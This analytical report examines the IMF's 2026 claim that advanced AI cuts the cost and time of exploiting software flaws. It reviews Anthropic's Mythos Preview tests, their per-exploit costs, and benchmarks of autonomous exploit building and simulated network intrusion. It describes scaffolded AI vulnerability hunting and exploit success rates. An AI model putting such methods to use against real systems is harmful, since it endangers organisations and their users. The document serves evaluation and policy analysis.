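# The IMF's May 2026 claim that AI cuts the time and cost of exploiting software vulnerabilities

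## What the IMF said in May 2026, and what its terms mean

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of about 190 countries that lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the stability of the world's financial system. On 7 May 2026 it published a blog post, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026). Its central claim was that advanced AI models sharply cut the time and cost of finding security flaws in software and using them in attacks. The IMF also said that attackers have the advantage because they can exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced a month earlier and had chosen not to release to the public.

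Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar of the IMF signed the post. Adrian is the Fund's Financial Counsellor and heads its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, where Gaidosch is a senior cyber security expert and Ravikumar a senior financial sector expert. Their positions gave the post some authority, but it was only about 900 words long, with no data and no description of a method. Some press coverage made it sound more substantial. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026), called it a "new report" and a "study". The Financial Times, in *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*, more accurately described it as "a blog post" by "senior IMF officials", and added that it was the Fund's first publication on the cyber threat from the latest models.

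Most of the finance ministers and central bankers at the April spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Washington had expected to talk about the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. But Mythos Preview dominated the meetings, The Irish Times reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Adrian was already urging governments that week to be "extremely proactive" in their cyber security policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026).

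Few of these people had seen the model at work. European regulators and bankers told reporters in Washington that they had not had a chance to test it. A banking executive thought the model would clearly be a serious matter if the claims about it were accurate, but that it was too early to know. The IMF published its May post three weeks later and did not report any test of its own.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

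On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it had not set out to build as a hacking tool. The company attributed the model's skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer IMF paper from June (the June Note). If that is right, other developers' models should gain the same skill as they improve, even if nobody intends it.

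That skill was also why Anthropic withheld the model from general release. The company warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in The Irish Times), and that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

Instead of launching the model publicly, the company set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them. Adrian and colleagues list twelve founding partners, $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations for the security of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. About 40 organisations had access, according to press reports. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* named Nvidia,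 Apple, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among them, and reported that British banks got access at the end of April. JPMorgan Chase had it from early on. But the group was mostly American, and the Financial Times noted that many banks elsewhere still had no access when the IMF published its post.

Within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was offering its own cyber security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group of vetted testers. In May, the IMF described a restricted cyber version of GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, as an effort to equip more defenders faster.

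### Four claims in one

What the IMF wrote about AI and software flaws comes to four separate statements:

1. Advanced AI models can "dramatically reduce the time and cost" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
2. Mythos Preview could do this "in every major operating system and web browser".
3. It could do so "even when used by non-experts".
4. Attackers have the advantage over defenders, because discovery and exploitation "can occur faster than patching and remediation".

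These claims are separate, and any of them could be true while another is false. A model might save an expert weeks of work but be useless to a beginner. It might be able to break every browser on the market but cost more than any criminal would pay. Even a cheap, easy-to-use tool that works on any software gives attackers no lasting advantage if defenders get it first and can install their fixes in time.

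The claims also require different kinds of evidence. Showing a cut in time and cost requires figures for how much the work took before. The claim about every major operating system requires a list of systems and, for each one, a flaw that the model found and an attack that worked. The claim about non-experts has to be tested with non-experts, and it matters a good deal whether they are professional programmers with no security training or people who cannot program. Testing the attackers' advantage means timing both attack and repair on the same flaws.

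The IMF post supplies little of this. It gives no number or baseline for "dramatically", names no operating system or browser, and doesn't say who the non-experts were. Its evidence is the Mythos example and the remark that such models carry out existing attack techniques "at machine speed". The post cites IMF analysis only for the point that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain banks' funding and raise doubts about their solvency, which has no bearing on whether AI makes attacks cheaper.

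The three bullet points under the IMF's heading "Financial stability implications" contain no figures either, and the rest of the post has none for what an exploit costs or how long it takes to build. In one bullet, the IMF makes the general point that attacks grow more dangerous when discovery and exploitation scale up quickly. Another is that finance shares its digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services, so an attack can spread from one sector to the next. The last is that institutions depend on a handful of software platforms, cloud providers and AI models, so a single weakness can hit many of them.

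The post is about financial stability rather than hacking, and the four statements are its premises. It argues that because banks run much of the same software, one flaw can expose many of them to attack at once, and that if several fail together, payments stall, lenders pull back and institutions have to sell assets into a falling market. The IMF acknowledged that limited access to the strongest models and the closed nature of much financial software still offered some protection, but it expected both to weaken. Most of its advice (stress tests, recovery plans, controls that stop an intruder from moving through a network) would be sensible even if AI changed rather little, but the urgency depends on the claims about speed and cost.

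### From a flaw to a break-in

Most of the vocabulary of this subject marks points along a single path, and an invented case shows where they fall.

Suppose a volunteer writes a small open-source program that reads invoice files, and dozens of banks build it into their payment systems. The program sets aside memory for a 64-character customer name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data it needs. Nobody notices the missing check for six years. It is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its design forbids.

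During those six years the flaw is a **zero-day**, a vulnerability that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (a bank owned by central banks), describes a black market that sells zero-days, stolen passwords and ready-made hacking tools. There is also a legal market, in which companies pay researchers to report flaws so the companies can repair them.

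On 3 March a researcher feeds the program an invoice with an extremely long name, and it crashes. Her invoice is a **proof of concept**, which shows that the flaw is real but gives her no control over anything. To gain control, she would need an **exploit**, a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something. The usual goal of a serious exploit is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program they like on the target machine. Getting there from a crash can be much harder than finding the flaw, because modern operating systems have defences meant to stop a memory error from doing more than crashing the program. Many flaws never lead to code execution. So claims that a model "finds" vulnerabilities and claims that it "exploits" them are about different skills.

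The researcher writes privately to the program's maintainer, the person who looks after the project, and promises to publish nothing until a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. This is called **coordinated disclosure**. On 1 May the maintainer releases a **patch**, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The flaw now has a numbered entry, called a **CVE**, in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and it receives a severity score. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that the score approaches ten when a flaw is easy to exploit, requires no special access and would do severe damage. A score of nine or above counts as critical.

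From this point the flaw is an **N-day**, meaning that it is public and has a fix that many systems have not yet installed. Bank A might install the fix on 4 May, while Bank B stays unprotected until 20 June because it has to test every change against an old payment system. Anyone can find the flaw by comparing the program's old code with the new to see what the maintainer changed. An attacker who had never heard of the invoice program in April can therefore start work on 1 May.

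If that attacker needs 60 days to build an exploit, both banks are safe. If an AI model cuts the work to two days, using the same technique on the same flaw, the exploit is ready on 3 May. Bank A is then open to attack for one day and Bank B for 48.

The outcome is worse if the attacker finds the flaw before the researcher does, say in February, because neither bank has a patch to install. Once the researcher reports the flaw, the maintainer knows about it, so it is strictly no longer a zero-day, but the banks are just as exposed until the patch is released. AI can also help the defenders act sooner. With a model's help, the researcher might have found the flaw in its first year and the maintainer might have written the patch in an afternoon, though Bank B would still have to test its old payment system.

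### The June Note

At the end of June, Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar published a Note on the same subject with two more IMF colleagues, Marina Moretti and Mahvash Qureshi. The Note runs to 20 pages and ends with seven recommendations for national authorities. It makes much the same argument as the May post but does not cite it. According to a disclaimer at the front, the views in the Note are the five authors' own and not necessarily those of the Fund's management or Executive Board, so it is imprecise to introduce them with "The IMF says".

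Other IMF staff later shared this worry. In October, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) listed cyberattacks as one of three rising dangers to markets, along with a slump in AI-related shares and a sharper rise in government borrowing costs. The piece introduced the Global Financial Stability Report, one of the Fund's main regular publications.

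The June Note offers more support for the claim than the May post did. Adrian and colleagues added an independent evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, test scores for Mythos Preview, and outside data on how soon attackers use a flaw after its disclosure. They still gave no figure for the cost of an exploit. They also moved Mythos Preview from the main argument to a box, as an "illustrative example" of broader trends, and emphasized scale, with existing kinds of attack becoming faster, more frequent and aimed at many more targets at once.

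Some of the wording in the June text is also more cautious. The May post says attackers "have the advantage", while the June text says AI is "potentially tilting the offense–defense balance in their favor". The June text says AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but it does not repeat the claim that non-experts could break into systems with Mythos Preview. The May post describes the model finding *and exploiting* flaws in every major operating system and browser. The corresponding June sentence covers only discovery, as does the Anthropic sentence about "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" that newspapers quoted in April. In the invoice example, discovery is the researcher causing a crash, and exploitation is a thief getting inside the bank. The May claim therefore needs evidence of working exploits, which only Anthropic was in a position to give when it announced the model.

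## Anthropic's demonstrations and what each exploit cost

Anthropic published its evidence of working exploits on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests in which the model searched real programs for flaws and tried to exploit them. Anthropic's researchers ran the tests themselves and chose which results to show, and outsiders could check only a few of those results in April. But the researchers did publish costs, times and failures, which is more than the IMF did.

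When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, it wrote that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws "have all dropped dramatically". The IMF later used similar wording. The supporting figures are in Anthropic's technical report.

### How the search worked

The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection. They started Mythos Preview inside it with a one-paragraph request that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it either reported that it had found nothing or wrote up a flaw with a proof of concept. For almost all the flaws, no human intervened after the first request.

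Hundreds of runs with the same request would often find the same flaw. To avoid this, the researchers first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles logins or raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then started each run from a different file, beginning with the highest-rated, and did many runs in parallel. In a final run, the model read each report and judged whether the flaw was "real and interesting", which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody.

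This is a simple scaffold (the program around an AI model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts). If the search had needed months of custom engineering for each target, the price of the model's computing time would be a poor guide to the price of an attack. Still, the people who wrote the request knew which programs were worth searching and could recognise a serious result.

Most of the flaws the team looked for were memory errors, like the overlong customer name in the invoice example. Operating systems and browsers contain a lot of code in languages that allow such errors, and a standard tool detects them as they happen, so false reports are easy to weed out. The team sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. Logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in someone who has no password, are harder to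 check because nothing crashes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check for these flaws.

Anthropic searched for previously unknown flaws because a model's training data may describe known ones. That data could not include a flaw nobody had found, so the model could not be recalling it.

### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and often used on firewalls and routers. In 1998 its developers added code to track which pieces of a network transmission had arrived. The code checked the end of a reported range but not the start. This omission was normally harmless, but combined with a second mistake nearby, it let anyone who could connect to the machine crash it, and nobody noticed for 27 years.

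Mythos Preview found this 27-year-old flaw in a search of about 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 in total, or at most $20 per run on average. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so anyone who wanted the flaw would have had to pay for the failed runs too.

If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, the search takes 1,000 runs on average, which cost $20,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 runs succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs, which cost $60,000. The assumption is crude, since the runs started from different files and one success is little evidence for any odds. Even so, the realistic cost of finding this particular flaw is hundreds of times higher than $50.

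The same money also bought "several dozen" other findings. If that means 36, the average price was about $540 per finding, including the crash flaw. It would be $800 with 24 others and about $330 with 60. But the findings were not equally valuable. The crash flaw was the most critical one in OpenBSD, and the researchers didn't say how many of the others were serious. For someone who wanted only the worst flaw, the price was up to $20,000, and that flaw could knock a machine offline but not take it over.

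Several hundred runs searching FFmpeg for vulnerabilities cost about $10,000. FFmpeg is a library for reading and writing video that nearly every major video service uses, and it is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Much of the testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random files and waits for a crash. Mythos Preview found a mistake from 2003 that became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010, and that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed since. A malicious video could make the program write a few bytes where it shouldn't. The researchers did not rate this flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The search also found several other important flaws. FFmpeg 8.1 already included fixes for three of the flaws, so the search cost roughly $3,300 per fixed flaw, and that figure falls as more are fixed.

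### From flaws to working exploits

The costs so far were for finding vulnerabilities. An internal benchmark gives some idea of how much harder it is to exploit them. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the highest, or about one takeover in 700 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model that was available to the public, reached the third step once and never went higher.

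The strongest demonstration was against FreeBSD, another open-source operating system. Its file-sharing service had a 17-year-old flaw in a routine that copied data from a network request into a space too small to hold it. An attacker anywhere on the internet could use the flaw to take complete control of a server running the service, without logging in. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit after several hours of scanning hundreds of files, with no human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues did not report what the exploit cost.

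The researchers acknowledged that the target was unusually easy to exploit because the defences that normally stop this kind of attack happened not to apply to that code. If they had only read the source, they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable.

A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, argued that the case required no special model. Three days after FreeBSD released its patch on 26 March, the security company Calif.io published an exploit it had built with Opus 4.6. Another company, AISLE, found that all eight freely downloadable models it tried could detect the flaw. Both results are weaker than Anthropic's, because Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to exploit the flaw, and recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than picking it out of hundreds of files. The criticism weakens the idea that only Mythos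 Preview could do such things, but it hardly affects the IMF's first claim, which was about advanced AI models in general. If cheaper models can do much of the same work, attacks become cheaper for more people.

The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws (N-days) from 2024 and 2025 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a program for each that would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded, and the team wrote up two of them. The first cost under $1,000 and took half a day. The second, which combined two flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

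| Target | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs | Remote crash and several dozen other findings | Under $20,000 | Not given |
| FFmpeg, several hundred runs | 16-year-old memory flaw and several others | About $10,000 | Not given |
| FreeBSD | Exploit giving full control over the network | Not given | Several hours |
| Linux, first N-day exploit | Full control from an ordinary account | Under $1,000 | Half a day |
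| Linux, second N-day exploit | Full control from an ordinary account | Under $2,000 | Under a day |

The two Linux prices are for successes that the researchers chose to show. Including the failures raises the cost per working exploit. If each of the 40 attempts cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and 21 of them worked (the smallest number that is more than half), the total would be $40,000 to $80,000. Each working exploit would still be cheap, at about $1,900 to $3,800.

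Both exploits work only if the attacker already has an account on the machine, with a network permission that most hardened systems switch off. In a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs when it attacked old Linux flaws, so part of the saving may come from reusing memorized human work. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains their two examples, because the model wrote similarly complex exploits for new flaws.

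### Cheap compared with what?

Anthropic's evidence is weakest on how much time and money the same work took before. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers (people companies hire to attack their own systems) said would have taken them weeks. The figure of weeks is the experts' estimate, and nobody timed them on the same task. The researchers don't say how many experts they asked or about how many exploits. Elsewhere they write that a skilled researcher usually needs "days to weeks" to turn a public flaw into an exploit.

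The saving depends heavily on whether a person would have needed days or weeks. If the $2,000 Linux exploit would have taken a person two working weeks, the model is cheaper than anyone who charges more than $200 a day, or $25 an hour, and few people who can write kernel exploits work for that. If the person needed only two days, the break-even rate rises to $1,000 a day and the saving is much less obvious, though the model would still have been faster.

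In a later study of N-days, Anthropic cited a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which found that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. This gives some support to "weeks", but those times may include long stretches when nobody was working on the flaw.

Market prices are not much more help. *Amazon AWS Firecracker up to 1.14.3/1.15.0 on x86-64 Virtio PCI Transport*, an entry in the commercial vulnerability database VulDB, prices an exploit for one flaw that Anthropic found at between $0 and $5,000. The two Linux exploits fall in the same range. But VulDB's prices may be calculated rather than observed, and this one applies to a flaw that is already public. An exploit is worth much more while no patch exists. At the other extreme, the website Live in the Future compared a "$20 bug" with a "$5 million exploit". Twenty dollars is the average cost of one OpenBSD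 run, and most of those runs did not find the famous flaw. That flaw also isn't comparable to an exploit worth millions, because it crashes a machine without giving anyone control of it.

Anthropic's prices also leave out a good deal:

- The company's researchers chose the targets, built the scaffold and read the results, and their salaries are not included.
- Professional contractors checked reports by hand before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. The researchers themselves spent several days verifying and writing up the two Linux exploits.
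- Some projects failed. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no exploit that works over a network, and the team gave no price for them. At $20 a run, 3,000 such scans would cost $60,000.
- An exploit is only one part of an attack. As Anthropic noted in its N-day study, attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

A criminal who needs one working exploit could skip some of this work, such as checking hundreds of reports for severity and writing to maintainers, and could test the exploit by running it. But in April a criminal couldn't simply buy time on Mythos Preview, so the published prices are best read as an estimate of what attacks might cost once a comparable model is on general sale.

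Harder problems cost far more. In later work on encryption, the same model developed two attacks for about $100,000 each, while people managed the project and verified the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. One target was a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its type, and neither attack posed an immediate threat to systems in use. A few thousand dollars is therefore a fair estimate for some Linux exploits, but not for AI-developed attacks in general.

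### 181 exploits for Firefox

The technical report compares how well two models exploited the same set of flaws. Opus 4.6 had earlier found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' JavaScript code, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

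Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document published with Mythos Preview, reports that the researchers sorted the Firefox crashes into 50 categories and ran five trials on each, 250 in all. Mythos Preview's 181 successes are therefore a rate of 72.4%, and Opus 4.6's two are 0.8%. But almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two, full success fell to 4.4%, which is 11 trials if the total was again 250. Mythos Preview was very good at spotting the two flaws most worth attacking and very reliable at exploiting them.

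The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, a major defence that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. It imitated only the part of the browser that handles page content. An attacker who used one of these exploits against a real Firefox user would still have had to break out of the sandbox.

None of this explains the gap between the models, because both had the same flaws to work with. The later N-day study also depends less on a couple of weak spots. In it, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. Epoch AI, a research group that combined about fifteen cyber security benchmarks, also judged the model a major advance in exploit development. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, called it a "step up".

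### "Every major operating system and every major web browser"

The IMF took this claim almost word for word from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues wrote near the start of their report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser". They did not list the systems they counted as major. Later, after discussing Linux, they wrote that the model had built exploits for flaws in "most other major operating systems". They did not explain the difference between "every" and "most".

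The results vary a lot across the named operating systems. On FreeBSD, a stranger could take over a machine through the network. On OpenBSD, the worst flaw caused a crash. On Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because the kernel's layered defences stopped it. Its only successful Linux exploits, nearly a dozen, each chained two to four flaws to give full control to someone who already had an ordinary user account.

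The April report does not name Windows, macOS, iOS or Android, the systems that most people and most office workers use. The researchers describe attacks on unnamed closed-source systems, including flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, but they could not publish details in April. The claim about "every major operating system" may well be true of these systems, but outsiders cannot check it from the report. Even if it is true, an exploit that needs an account on the machine counts towards it just as much as one that works over the internet. A reader of the IMF post could easily assume that all the exploits work over the internet.

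There is less evidence for the browser exploits, because none of the browsers had patched the flaws behind them when the report came out. Mozilla's later *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes an "unprecedented number" of hidden security bugs that the company found and fixed with the help of this and other models. This supports the claim about finding flaws, but not the claim about exploiting them in every browser.

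The report also leaves unclear how much of the browser work the model did alone. According to Carlini and colleagues, it independently found the flaws it needed in several browsers and combined them into a first exploit. The researchers "then worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". This joint work produced one web page that could read data belonging to another site, such as the visitor's bank, and another that gave an attacker access to the core of the visitor's operating system. Elsewhere, the report lists an exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox among those the model wrote autonomously. These may have been different exploits, but if they were the same one, the model had expert help with the most alarming demonstration in the report.

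Mythos Preview also could not exploit a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud server. The flaw would let one customer corrupt the host's memory. The researchers withheld the product's name, but it was probably Amazon's Firecracker. GCVE, a public vulnerability catalogue, credits Anthropic with finding a Firecracker flaw of this type, and the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), dates from the evening of 7 April. According to NVD, an attacker could crash Firecracker but could run code on the host only under additional conditions, which is consistent with the model's failure.

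### What outsiders could check

In April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Coordinated disclosure gave Anthropic a good reason to withhold details, but it left readers with very little evidence. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thought it "odd" that a company claiming to have found thousands of serious flaws had named only one CVE, the FreeBSD one. He added in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that even this CVE was missing from the public list of findings that Anthropic later set up, though it was listed by November.

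The "thousands" figure was partly an extrapolation. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly for 89% of the reports and were within one level for 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the remaining reports, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

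The overall rate did hold. On the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports, outside firms had rated 1,868 findings by 2 November, and their ratings matched those of Claude models exactly in 88.0% of cases. But the many findings that both sides rated "high" raise that average. Of the 302 findings that Claude models had called critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. They moved another 110 down to high and the remaining 22 lower still. If April's critical flaws were similar, about 560 out of a thousand would keep that rating, and most of the rest would still be rated high.

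For the flaws it could not yet describe, the team used a cryptographic commitment based on a hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find a different document that produces the same string. Anthropic could therefore publish the hash of a secret report in April and the report itself months later, and anyone could verify that the report had existed in April. The hash doesn't show that the report is any good, and the researchers themselves pointed out that the files "could be empty".

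Anthropic published 15 hashes and promised to release the document behind each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The deadline for anything reported by 7 April was therefore 20 August at the latest. Six of the hashes were for exploits and reports on gaining full control from an ordinary account, three were for flaws in cryptography libraries and two were for browser exploits. The other four covered the virtual machine monitor, a smartphone lock screen, a remote crash of an unnamed operating system and a logic flaw in Linux.

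Identifying which of the flaws behind the 15 hashes from April have since become public takes some guesswork. The dashboard lists thousands of hashes, but *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they come from a different version of the formula, so readers can't look up the April hashes there and have to match the flaws by description. The dashboard includes a complete bypass of certificate checks in the cryptography library Botan, the flaw in Firecracker, a FreeBSD flaw, and two Linux flaws that give an ordinary user full control. If all five are flaws from April, they account for eight of the 15 hashes, because the FreeBSD flaw and the two Linux flaws had two hashes each. A certificate-forgery flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library, might account for a ninth.

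These matches are plausible, but only the original April documents could prove them. None of the dashboard's published findings resembles the two browser exploits or the lock-screen bypass. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so exploits for closed browsers and phones would not appear there even after the companies fixed the flaws.

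## Controlled tests of how well models build exploits

Outsiders can test how well a model builds exploits far better than how well it finds flaws. To test exploit building, they choose a flaw that has already been fixed, give the model the old version of the software and see whether it gains control of it. The result is yes or no, and others can repeat the test with other models. Discovery is much harder to score because old flaws may be in the model's training data, and nobody knows how many flaws current software contains, so nobody can count the ones the model missed.

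Most tests published since April are therefore about exploits. They also avoid the main problem with Anthropic's own demonstrations, which is that outsiders could not see most of the flaws involved.

### Break-ins on a simulated network

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

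Each puzzle tests one or two skills. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can try a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from looking around a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

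AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and did not give a price in dollars. As a rough estimate, if an expert charges $100 an hour, 20 hours cost $2,000, so a model that succeeds three times in ten is cheaper if each attempt costs less than $600. This assumes that failed attempts are harmless to the attacker, but a failure against a real company might set off an alarm and end the attack.

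The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have alerted a security team. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher scores for a newer version of the same model. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished "Cooling Tower", and had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the machinery. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so within weeks a second company had a model about as good at this test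 as the one that had alarmed the finance ministers.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than either trend predicted, but AISI can't tell by how much because it has too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

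### ExploitBench: 41 flaws in a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on a narrower and harder task. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript code in the Chrome and Edge browsers and many other programs. The model gets a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. An attacker is in much the same position on the day a patch comes out.

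Lee and Brumley score 16 separate abilities on five levels, whereas many older tests simply counted a crash as a success. A program checks each ability, without a human or AI judge. For example, it hides a random number in memory that a web page should not be able to reach, and the model's exploit has to report the number. The exploit has to work in all three rounds, with a new number each time. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and the best results counted.

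| Level reached (number of flaws out of 41) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw, for instance with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reaches memory outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the models widens towards the bottom of the table. GPT-5.5 triggered almost three quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but turned none of them into a full exploit. The two models would have looked fairly similar in a test that only measured whether they could cause a crash.

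Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the scaffold reminded the model to keep going or to finish up. Mythos Preview fully exploited 16 flaws in this version, including some it had not exploited without the reminders. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), puts its total across both versions at 21 of 41. No other model fully exploited any flaw with either version of the standard scaffold, but GPT-5.5 exploited one when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own scaffold.

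In a real attack, success would roughly mean that a malicious web page had taken over its own browser tab. The test kept V8's inner sandbox on, as Chrome does, but left out the browser's outer sandbox, as did Anthropic's Firefox test. A real attacker would still face that outer sandbox, and the attack would work only on people who had not yet installed the patch.

Exploits for some of these flaws are public, so a model could be repeating what it had read. Mythos Preview did more than that in at least one case, which is hard to explain by memory. The known exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's version worked almost every time. Lee had once privately discussed the plan the model used with the developer of a known exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. According to Lee, there was no public information on the technique.

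In July, British and American government testers used the benchmark to evaluate a Chinese model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### ExploitGym: 898 flaws, two hours each

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covered far more software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret text that only code with forbidden privileges can read. An AI judge then reviews the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

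Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview's successes took 55 minutes on average. Its 17% success rate somewhat understates its skill, because many of the flaws can't lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the 898 can. If 65% can, about 584 are exploitable, and Mythos Preview exploited 27% of those.

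For the main results, though, Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences such as address randomisation, which moves a program's code and data around in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. They then switched the defences on and repeated the attempts that had worked. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and Opus 4.6's from 15 to zero. These lower figures are closer to what an attacker would get on a normally configured machine, but they still leave out the steps of an attack that come before and after the exploit.

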